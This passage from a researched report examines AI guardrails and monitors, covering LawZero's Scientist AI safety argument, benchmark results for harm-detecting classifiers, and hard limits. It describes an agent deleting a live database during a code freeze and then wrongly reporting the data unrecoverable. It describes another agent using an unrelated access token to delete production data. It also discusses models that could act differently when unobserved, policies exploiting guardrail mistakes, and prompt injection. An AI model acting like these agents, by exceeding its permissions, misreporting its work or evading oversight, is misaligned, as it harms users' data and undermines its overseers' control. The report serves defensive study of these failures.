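The probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the dangerous fractions in all the bands, weighted by the chance that training ends in each band. Before training, the dangerous fraction in any band is at most R_shell, by the definition of R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, by the definition of C_bad. After training, the dangerous fraction in every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the probability of a dangerous predictor.

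The theorem would still hold, with an enormous C_bad, for a training method that produced dangerous predictors every time. It requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach predictors that had no chance of arising at the start. The safety argument also needs C_bad to be small enough to make the product tiny, and the paper gives only informal reasons for that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result is just algebra once the limit on enrichment is assumed, and that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

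They suggest two ways to look for dangerous predictors. Researchers could train many small predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in a group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them. Researchers could also test whether anything that affects training, such as the size of a predictor's gradients, predicts which members of a group are dangerous. If it does, training could be favouring the dangerous ones by accident.

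### How much rarity proves

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them as safe, which makes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one in a hundred predictors in a band makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

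0.01^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues call this a heuristic that assumes the errors are independent, an assumption their theorem does not make. That assumption accounts for nearly all of the result. A single flaw, such as mistaking a user's growing dependence on the chatbot for recovery, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be at least 10⁻⁶. If training then made such predictors a thousand times more common in their band, the fraction would rise to 10⁻³.

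An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that dangerous errors are rare. For example, a predictor's errors could be represented as an arrow with a million components, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If the arrow points in a random direction, those 10,000 components account on average for 1 per cent of its squared length. If danger begins at 2 per cent, the paper's formula puts the chance of reaching it at no more than about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. But a network's errors have common causes, so they don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues allow for this and note that the protection can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

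Even extreme rarity before training is weak evidence about what training will produce. Bengio estimates that if one move in a hundred is good at each of 100 turns in a game of Go, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding a winning line. Programs trained on wins and losses nevertheless beat the best human players, because the rewards reinforced good moves. Bengio argues that his training method contains no comparable signal favoring harm. C_bad being small depends on that claim, which consequence-invariance supports only in part, because it rules out deliberate rewards for consequences but not accidental correlations.

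Useful predictors are also extremely rare among random networks. The theorem allows for this by comparing predictors within the same loss band, so what matters is the fraction of accurate networks that are dangerous. But R_shell measures that fraction among networks that reached a low loss by luck, which nobody will ever observe. Networks that reach it through training are likely to have reusable internal machinery for modelling people, plans and deception, because it helps them predict. A small change to such a network might redirect this machinery and produce thousands of matching errors, whereas a network that was accurate by luck would need thousands of separate coincidences to produce them. Any such difference between trained and lucky networks goes into C_bad, so we can't learn its size from random networks alone.

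### An optimiser inside the network

Training for accurate prediction might also produce a network that internally searches for ways to reach a goal nobody rewarded. For instance, a network that gets better at forecasting by planning its own calculations might come to plan other things. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors makes no difference, because an inner optimiser, a random fault and a misleading theory of the world all do harm through the same kind of coordinated underestimates, which the theorem already accounts for. They add that such errors raise J, so training works against them.

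The penalty may be small, however. If J averages over a billion queries, 10,000 badly wrong answers make up only 0.001 per cent of them. The design requires training to give a minimum weight to queries about harm, which raises the penalty, but the number of possible queries about harm is also vast. If the ability to plan improves prediction, training will favour networks that have it, and some of those might also have goals, so an inner optimiser is not a random fault. How often that happens is part of C_bad, so the theorem covers this worry, but the reply gives no evidence that the risk is low.

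### Beliefs that stay out of the answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, when its answers could differ from that. A guardrail that represents a plan as harmful but reports it as safe would be useless. Bengio and colleagues address this partly with the separate wording for facts, which lets people ask what is true instead of what someone would say. They also rely on the Explainer, whose statements put the reasons for an answer into ordinary sentences. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should contain inconsistent probabilities, which J penalises.

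Bengio and colleagues say that this only partly solves the problem, since a network may represent things it can't express in sentences. They also let their predictor answer directly, in a single pass through the network without the Explainer, which leaves no chain of reasons to check. They fall back on the claim that a hidden belief can do serious damage only if it produces many coordinated errors, so their argument again depends on the theorem. Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a complete solution, because a cautious scaffold can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. This protects against a predictor that withholds knowledge, but not against confident false answers, which his guarantee excludes only in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

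### Several world models that fit the same data

More than one causal model can fit the same data, and a predictor with a hidden preference could choose the one that serves that preference. The greenhouse records left out the weather, so they fit two models equally well. In one, a wide valve raises the risk of wilting from 20 to 25 per cent. In the other, the extra water halves the risk, but the owner used it on hot days, when wilting was more likely.

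| | Risk if the program sets the valve wide | Risk if it sets the valve narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Water does harm | 25% | 20% |
| Water helps, heat does harm | 17.5% | 35% |
| Average, with equal weight on both | 21.25% | 27.5% |

A predictor that reports only the first model favours the narrow valve setting, and one that reports only the second favours the wide setting. Reporting either model alone would depart from the training target, which is the posterior. The posterior averages over every model according to the prior and the data, so the predictor has no choice about which models to include. Here the posterior favours the wide setting unless the first model has more than about 78 per cent of the weight.

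An average can also include models in which a hidden malicious agent is responsible for much of the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can represent such an agent without being one, just as a historian can describe a tyrant. If such a model had a lot of weight, an honest predictor would assign a high probability to the agent's crimes, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. People could also find the model by asking for explanations.

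This reply is convincing for the exact posterior, but a real network can't average over every program and has to approximate. If it considers only a few programs, its forecasts will depend on which ones it leaves out, and nobody can calculate the correct average to check them. The result also depends on the prior, which the developers choose. Bengio and colleagues assume it is neutral, and their argument excludes any prior or dataset designed to make the posterior itself harmful.

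### Retraining on the system's own actions

The repair that Douglas and colleagues studied, retraining an agent on its own games, breaks consequence-invariance if the developer keeps only the games the agent won. Bengio and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover training the predictor through its own interactions and their results.

Another version of the repair follows the rule. The developer records every game, won or lost, marks the system's own moves as interventions, and adds the records to the dataset for a new training run. The next predictor learns how often this system wins after each opening, and the scaffold can then choose the better opening. The agent improves, but the scaffold selects the winning moves, and the predictor only has to be accurate.

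Over several rounds of training, though, the loop between the predictor and the world partly returns, because one predictor's forecasts affect the events in the next one's dataset. If the first predictor's published warnings set off bank runs, the new dataset will contain many bank runs. Marking the forecasts as interventions should allow the second predictor to learn that the warnings caused them, provided that the published figures varied enough to reveal the effect. No training signal rewards the first predictor for influencing events, but the theorem covers only a single training run on a fixed dataset and doesn't bound the outcome of a series of training runs.

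Ordinary business practice could also bring back the selection that the rule excludes. Suppose a company releases two predictors and bases the next version on the one its customers prefer. No gradient depended on a consequence, but the company has still selected a predictor for its effects on people. As Bengio and colleagues describe the design, results after release may not influence the choice of later predictors. A company that followed it would have to give up one of the most common ways of improving a product.

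### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero announced the paper on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and refers to experiments that would test them. The only experimental study listed on LawZero's *Research* page examines existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching off some of its activations (dropout) or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish dropout from noise.

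This matters for the safety argument because developers have used dropout during training, and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can distinguish dropout from added noise might be able to tell whether it is in training. If it also had a hidden goal, it could behave well during training and differently afterwards. The study shows that ordinary language models can detect such a difference, but not that any of them uses it to change their behaviour after training.

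Bengio and colleagues do not present a trained Scientist AI predictor. Producing one would be expensive because they would not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. As a cheaper experiment, they suggest training such a model further on contextualised data with the new objective, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. The coin test would be a natural part of that comparison.

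In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) says will help it train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. According to Wiblin, critics question whether the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the most advanced models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

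## What a guardrail that predicts harm must do

LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic. For the web server, the guardrail might be used to prevent the loss of customer data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a prediction of harm from a system with no goals is enough to prevent a bad action. In practice, somebody also has to describe the harm, choose a threshold, track risks that build up, and decide what happens after an action is blocked.

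### The rule for a single action

The rule proposed by Bengio and colleagues uses *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50 per cent, −4.60 at 1 per cent and 4.60 at 99 per cent. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds always doubles the odds.

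The guardrail queries the predictor twice about the harmful event, once on the assumption that the system goes ahead and once on the assumption that it holds back. Both queries use do(), for the same reason as in the greenhouse. The guardrail blocks the proposal if

log-odds P(harm | do(go ahead)) − log-odds P(harm | do(hold back)) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In the example, doing nothing carries some risk because attackers might use the open flaw.

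| | P(customer data are lost) | Log-odds | Increase over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.010 | −4.60 | |
| Test on a copy first | 0.013 | −4.33 | 0.27 |
| Patch now | 0.060 | −2.75 | 1.84 |

If α is 0.5, the guardrail allows the system to test on a copy but stops it from patching now. Any action that would raise the chance of losing data above about 1.6 per cent is too risky.

The rule uses odds, so it is strict about rare harms and lenient about likely ones. The same threshold blocks an action that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million, but allows one that raises it from 50 per cent to 62 per cent. This strictness suits catastrophes, but the leniency becomes a problem once a series of actions has already made harm likely.

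### Small risks that add up

Suppose the repair takes twenty steps, and each raises the log-odds of losing customer data by as much as testing on a copy does, about 0.265. The guardrail allows every step because each increase is below the threshold of 0.5. Together, the steps add about 5.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 200 and raises the chance of losing the data from 1 per cent to about 67 per cent.

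This can happen because the guardrail compares each step with the situation left by the earlier steps, so the baseline gets worse as the work goes on. The total is lower if each step instead carries a separate 0.3 per cent chance of destroying the data. Twenty steps then raise the overall chance to about 7 per cent, an increase of about 2 in log-odds. That is still more than the increase from patching now, which the guardrail would have blocked.

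Bengio and colleagues therefore also limit the increase in log-odds over the whole deployment. They use this limit, A_safe, to define a dangerous predictor. Keeping every step below α doesn't guarantee that the total stays below A_safe. They treat staying below A_safe as a separate condition that designers have to check or assume, and say that designers must also establish how the increases from single steps combine.

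If the increases simply add up, the designers can share out A_safe as a budget. Suppose they set it at 1 for the whole repair, which allows the risk to rise from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Dividing it equally among the twenty steps allows 0.05 for each, which isn't enough to test on a copy even once. Keeping a running total instead would allow three steps of 0.27 and block the fourth. The system can't finish this repair either way, so a budget is useful only if the agent can find steps that add much less risk.

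The designers also have to decide when the budget resets, which the paper leaves to future work. If it resets every night, an agent could cause a harm that takes a month to build up without ever exceeding the budget. The scaffold also has to include earlier actions in each query, because the predictor has no memory of its own and would otherwise treat the twentieth step like the first.

### Describing the harm

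The designers describe the harmful event in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that other proposals for provably safe AI need a mathematical formula for harm, which he considers essentially impossible to write for harms involving people and society. An ordinary sentence can be ambiguous, but the predictor is meant to spread its probability over the possible readings. Suppose a patch is certain to erase the day's orders, which a backup will restore ten minutes later. If the predictor gives a 10 per cent chance to the reading in which a temporary loss counts as "lost", it should report at least that chance of harm, and the guardrail will block the patch.

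Ambiguity can also weaken the guardrail, because the rule compares two probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that "customer data are lost" covers some records that the company mislaid last year. Under that reading, the harm has already happened, whatever anyone does tonight. The chance of harm becomes 10.9 per cent for doing nothing and 15.4 per cent for patching now. The log-odds differ by only 0.40, so the guardrail allows the action it blocked before. A narrower description, such as "tonight's work permanently destroys customer data", would avoid this.

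The guardrail also can't block a harm that no reading of the description covers. If the description covers only data loss, the guardrail wouldn't stop an agent from publishing the customer list on the internet, because no data would be lost. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right event is very difficult, and that a description able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say the description needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. A bad description therefore wouldn't give the predictor a bad goal, but it could still leave the customers unprotected.

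Even a clear description of a harm has to be connected to evidence. If the system learns about lost data from a monitoring program, "data are lost" and "the monitor records a loss" fit the evidence equally well as long as the monitor works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that more data of this kind won't favour the first interpretation, which is the intended one, and will count against it if the monitor ever fails. They suggest keeping both interpretations under consideration and treating tampering with the monitor as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

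### Estimating rare events accurately

Small errors in the estimates can change whether the guardrail blocks an action. With α at 0.5, it allows testing on a copy at an estimated risk of 1.3 per cent, but would block it at 1.8 per cent. An error of half a percentage point, small by most standards, could therefore block a reasonable action.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the predictor puts the risk of patching now at 1.5 per cent instead of 6 per cent, the increase is 0.41 and the guardrail lets the patch through. The guardrail also lets it through if the predictor puts the risk of doing nothing at 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, because the increase is then only 0.43.

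Bengio and colleagues advise designers to set the threshold α conservatively to allow for such errors. They suggest future work on separately estimating how wrong the predictor might be, so that the threshold can be stricter where its answers are less reliable.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a guardrail's estimates are good enough. If 5 in every 100 proposed actions are dangerous, a guardrail that allows everything is right 95 per cent of the time but catches no dangerous actions. Two more useful measures are the *detection rate*, the share of dangerous actions a guardrail catches, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions it blocks.

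### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

The posterior averages over theories, so it can hide a small chance that the situation is very dangerous. Suppose the predictor has three theories about the web server's backup.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of losing data when testing on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | 70% | 0.5% |
| The backup lacks the last day's records | 25% | 1.8% |
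| The backup is unreadable | 5% | 10% |

The 1.3 per cent risk that the guardrail allowed is an average. But if the backup is unreadable, the true risk is 10 per cent.

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues deals with this by relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In one version, the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the risk it predicts, and uses the prediction from the theory with the highest product. The products here are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50 per cent, so the guardrail uses the third theory and reports a risk of 10 per cent. The paper proves that, after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the reported risk is at least as high as the true one. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers.

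An agent's observations aren't independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. In this case, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it, and reports the highest risk any of them predicts. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps the first two theories in the table and reports 1.8 per cent. With 0.01, it keeps all three and reports 10 per cent.

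The designers can choose how likely this bound is to hold. For it to hold at every step with probability 1 − δ, the fraction must be smaller than δ multiplied by the true theory's probability before any data. If that probability was 20 per cent and the designers accept a 10 per cent chance of failure, the fraction must be below 0.02. A full theory of a server, its users and its attackers would start with a probability far below 20 per cent. The guardrail would then have to keep very many theories, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem.

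Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game, which they ran 10,000 times for each setting. An agent chose among ten levers up to 25 times and tried to get high payouts, but the machine exploded if any single payout was above a limit. When the fraction was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it was close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common. It also usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent. At intermediate settings, the pessimistic guardrail sometimes did slightly better than one that used the average and sometimes slightly worse.

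Another guardrail in the experiment was given the true payouts. Explosions were still common when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10 per cent. If each action carries a 10 per cent risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. A guardrail therefore needs a budget for total risk even when its estimates are perfect.

The 2024 bounds are stronger than the 2026 guarantee in one respect, because they apply to the true probability of harm and not just the posterior probability. But using them requires calculating the posterior over theories and searching it for pessimistic ones, which nobody can do exactly for a realistic problem. The 2026 rule needs only two probabilities from a trained network.

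### What the system does after a block

Withholding an answer usually leaves the world as it was, but stopping an action may not. For example, a system that has moved half the customer records to a new database can't safely stop there. Bengio and colleagues say their rule assumes that holding back is the cautious choice. When holding back isn't cautious, an agent needs a conservative default action or policy.

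The choice of default also affects what the guardrail allows. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and attackers are already using the flaw, so the default carries a 30 per cent chance of losing customer data. An untested repair with a 40 per cent chance of losing the data raises the log-odds by only 0.44, and the guardrail allows it. If the default is instead to disconnect the server from the internet, which carries a 2 per cent chance, the same repair with the same 40 per cent estimate raises the log-odds by 3.49, and the guardrail blocks it.

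Lu and Bengio write that the software can respond to a worrying prediction by imposing extra controls, asking the agent for a revised plan, referring the decision to a person, or switching to a safe fallback. Each response has drawbacks. For example, disconnecting the server stops the company's business, and a person may not be awake to answer.

### A policy that learns the guardrail's mistakes

Asking for a revised plan also gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action approved. If a guardrail misses one harmful proposal in a hundred and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a hundred harmful proposals has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the guardrail and just keeps revising its plan until one passes.

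If a developer rewards a policy for completing tasks while a guardrail checks its actions, the policy will learn to propose whatever the guardrail allows, including actions it allows by mistake. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a policy might find such loopholes if its training data included the guardrail's past decisions, and he called the fully adversarial case "hopeless".

Bengio plans to address this by training the policy and the guardrail as one network. The network would give a confidence interval for each estimate, so that training can avoid optimising the policy where the guardrail is uncertain. For example, suppose two repairs each have an estimated 1.2 per cent chance of losing data, but the interval is 1.0 to 1.4 per cent for the first and 0.1 to 20 per cent for the second. Training could then favour the first repair, even if the second would be faster.

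This would remove a pressure that exists whenever a developer trains a policy against a fixed guardrail, but only if the intervals are wide wherever the estimates are badly wrong. A confident mistake comes with a narrow interval, so training could still reinforce actions that exploit it. Bengio said he has a method for training the intervals but that his mathematical guarantee doesn't need them, because the guarantee relies on the same kind of argument as the one for the predictor.

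The published theorem on dangerous predictors doesn't extend to this design, because a useful policy has to favour actions for their effects. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work. They also don't address hostile queries, although they give reasons to expect some resistance to them. Until someone publishes a corresponding argument for a policy, the case for joint training rests mainly on Bengio's description of it.

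A policy and a guardrail that share a network may also share its blind spots. If the network never learned that a certain command erases backups, the policy may propose the command and the guardrail may approve it. In the interview, Wiblin questioned Anthropic's use of its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and suggested that a model built very differently would be a more independent monitor. Bengio agreed, though he was mainly worried about deception. Honest training is supposed to prevent deception, but two honest components can still lack the same knowledge.

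Joint training can't help with LawZero's first product, because the companies that buy the guardrail will already have trained their agents. Bengio expects a guardrail to need less computing power than a full agent, since it specialises in predicting harm. But he also warns that an agent could defeat a monitor less capable than itself. Only experiments can show how much smaller than the agent a guardrail can be and still work.

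### How well present guardrails detect harm

Iulian Serban of LawZero has called the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for guarding frontier systems, but no such guardrail is available to test. The evidence so far comes from ordinary language models that judge or forecast an agent's actions. Their failures show how difficult the task is, but they don't refute LawZero's approach, because these models don't meet its conditions for honesty.

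In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested four guardrails for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They collected 324 proposed actions, which people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. The best one, built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave the right label 79.9 per cent of the time. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 69 per cent of the unsafe actions unsafe and blocked about 4 per cent of the allowed ones. It also blocked some unsafe actions by labelling them unrelated. Of the 244 unsafe or unrelated actions, it let about 24 through.

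A guardrail that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guardrail DeAction was 84 per cent accurate on its own benchmark but 58 per cent accurate on OSGuard, where it recognised only 21 per cent of the unsafe actions.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then tested the best guardrail on 45 complete tasks. Each task had harmless instructions but an obvious shortcut that would cause damage. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also held other history. Deleting everything would complete the task but also destroy records the user wanted to keep. If the guardrail blocked three proposals in a row, the run ended.

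| Result, out of 45 tasks | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would otherwise have been safe. These are single runs with 2025 models, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two tests. The guardrail judged most isolated actions correctly but prevented few of the harmful outcomes in full tasks. The unsafe actions in those tasks looked like ordinary progress, and all the guardrails did much worse on actions drawn from such tasks.

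Forecasting might help with this by letting a guardrail assess more than the next action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received no forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose every eligible action had to pass a forecast-based check. In the main experiments, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster. The table shows how agents without forecasts and agents with the compulsory check performed on office-style software tasks. The safety score falls when an agent exceeds its permitted use of tools, files or information, and 100 is the best possible score on both measures.

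| | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, compulsory check | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The compulsory check improved safety for all four models, but three of them completed less of their work. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens. The check was less useful in a simulation of household tasks, where the share of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models.

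Optional forecasts helped little. On the software tasks, the agents asked for at least one forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They usually changed their next action after receiving one, but at most 20 per cent of the recorded cases went from unsafe to safe. A forecast could also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish a document.

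Some of these failures came from the forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs, several often failed to detect risks more than one action ahead, even where their overall accuracy stayed high. To forecast a later risk, a model has to predict what the agent will do as well as what the action will cause. *SafePred* (2026), which introduced a predictive guardrail, found that such guardrails recognised long-term risks better than reactive ones. Its analysis of failures concluded that a predictive guardrail's reasoning and the quality of the written safety policy limit how well it works.

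Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation of each risk with irrelevant text raised safety by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. They interpret this as evidence that the agents weren't really using the forecasts. But the software kept the original verdict on whether each action was risky, so it could still block the same kinds of action. The drop in completion suggests that the explanations had been helping the agent find acceptable alternatives.

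Reversing the verdicts as well raised the safety score to 90.1, the highest in the comparison, even though the check then blocked actions that seemed safe and allowed ones that seemed risky. Task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of completed work.

In another variation, the researchers replaced the forecasts with the observed result of trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. Knowing each action's immediate result was not enough to keep the whole run safe, as we would expect from the calculation with twenty small steps.

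### A guardrail in everyday use

Many people use the guardrail in Anthropic's Claude Code called "auto mode", which sends proposed actions to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic designed it after incidents in which agents took more initiative than users wanted. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the classifier had become the standard check on most of the company's subscription plans.

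The classifier works in two stages, and the second reviews whatever the first flags. A summary by gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's own test results.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

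The second stage removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Developers have a strong reason to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, because agents take so many actions. If errors are independent, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent gives a run of 300 harmless actions about a 70 per cent chance of at least one needless block.

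The classifier blocks far more dangerous commands than the human approval it replaces. According to figures from Anthropic reported by Hyrax, people testing Claude Code stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after more than 50 approval requests. Referring a risky action to a person is therefore a weak safeguard if the person receives such requests all day.

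A stress test by other researchers found a far lower detection rate, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 128 maintenance jobs, such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service. The instructions varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions labelled unsafe, or 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of the 111 labelled safe, or 20 per cent. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and a label could depend on how one read a vague instruction. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a test with clear right answers, but it suggests that Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate doesn't apply to every kind of work.

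Part of the problem was that only 160 of the 253 actions reached the last check. Among those, the miss rate was 70 per cent. A guardrail can block only what the surrounding software sends to it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that even if a guardrail receives every action, one that relies on a language model's judgement can only make violations less likely, whereas ordinary code can enforce certain rules every time.

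## Limits built into what the system is able to do

A company that doesn't want its agent to delete the customer database can write an instruction, add a guardrail or impose a hard limit, each of which relies on something different.

| | In this case | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt contains the sentence "Never delete the customer database" | The model has to follow the sentence |
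| Guardrail | A classifier examines each command and blocks those it rates as likely to destroy data | The classifier has to recognise the dangerous command |
| Hard limit | The agent's database account has no permission to delete anything | Somebody has to set the permission correctly and leave the agent no other account |

Instructions are quick to write and can cover situations that nobody has listed. Permissions cover only what somebody thought to restrict, but they apply regardless of why the agent issued a command. Many systems use both. OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, has five independent layers of protection: rules in the prompt, a list of permitted tools for each agent, requests for the user's approval, checks inside the tools (including a list of dangerous command patterns), and scripts that let users block particular actions. If the model disregards the prompt, the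 other four layers still apply.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the users had written eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. It deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that the records were unrecoverable.

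The agent could do this because the test version and the live application shared one database. Replit then gave each its own database, and its agent's sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's documentation. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data, even if the agent had ignored every warning. But the separation doesn't enforce a freeze. As SaaStr points out, the agent could still change code after users told it to stop.

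Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data, which took nine seconds.

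The agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program that keeps versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the rule's wording didn't strictly cover, although its purpose was obvious. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because the model wrote it afterward. Crane's broader conclusion, that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing," has better support.

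A token with narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion, depending on how it was limited. Crane had created the original token to manage web domains, without realising that it gave access to everything in the account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the hosting company Railway writes that the company already offered tokens limited to one project or environment. A token for the test environment could not have deleted live data. But managing the live site's domains may require a token for the live environment. In that case, only a token restricted to domain changes would have protected the database, and Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations.

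Railway recovered the data. It already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, and it then applied the same delay to deletions requested by programs, as *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced. The delay protects data even if nobody foresees why an agent might delete it.

Crane and Abdelwahab both have an interest in who is blamed, but they agree about the command and the token. Two incidents can't show how often agents disregard instructions. Measuring that requires controlled tests.

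### What the common limits stop

The simplest hard limit is to leave a tool out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can only retrieve a link to the customer's last order or point to the right settings page. Leaving a tool out works as long as the remaining tools can't do the same job. The PocketOS agent didn't need a tool for deleting volumes, because it could run commands and one of them sent the deletion request. Permissions are more robust in this respect, since they apply at the database, whichever tool the command comes from.

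A *sandbox* is an environment with few connections to anything else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing and running its own code. The sandbox prevents harmful code from altering live systems or contacting outside servers, but private data can still leave in the answer. Tallam and Miller (2025) similarly note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if a sandbox permits email, an agent can send out sensitive data in a message that looks plausible.

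Human approval is only partly a hard limit. Code holds the action until somebody decides, but that person can judge wrongly, and the people who tested Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that users who aren't computer experts won't understand many commands, and that an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent. Approval works better when the user can see the result, such as a draft email, but even then the email could contain stolen data in invisible characters.

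A spending cap limits how much an agent does, whatever it is doing. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) capped one set of experiments at US$10 per run, and one run ended at hour 43 of a planned 48 only because it reached the cap. A cap is useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but it would not have saved Crane's database, because a single cheap request deleted it.

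### How CaMeL fixes the plan before reading untrusted text

None of these limits depends on why an agent takes a permitted action, which matters because an outsider may have caused the agent to take it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will process, such as an email or a web page. The basic agent loop adds every observation to the prompt, so the attacker's sentences can influence the next action just as the user's can.

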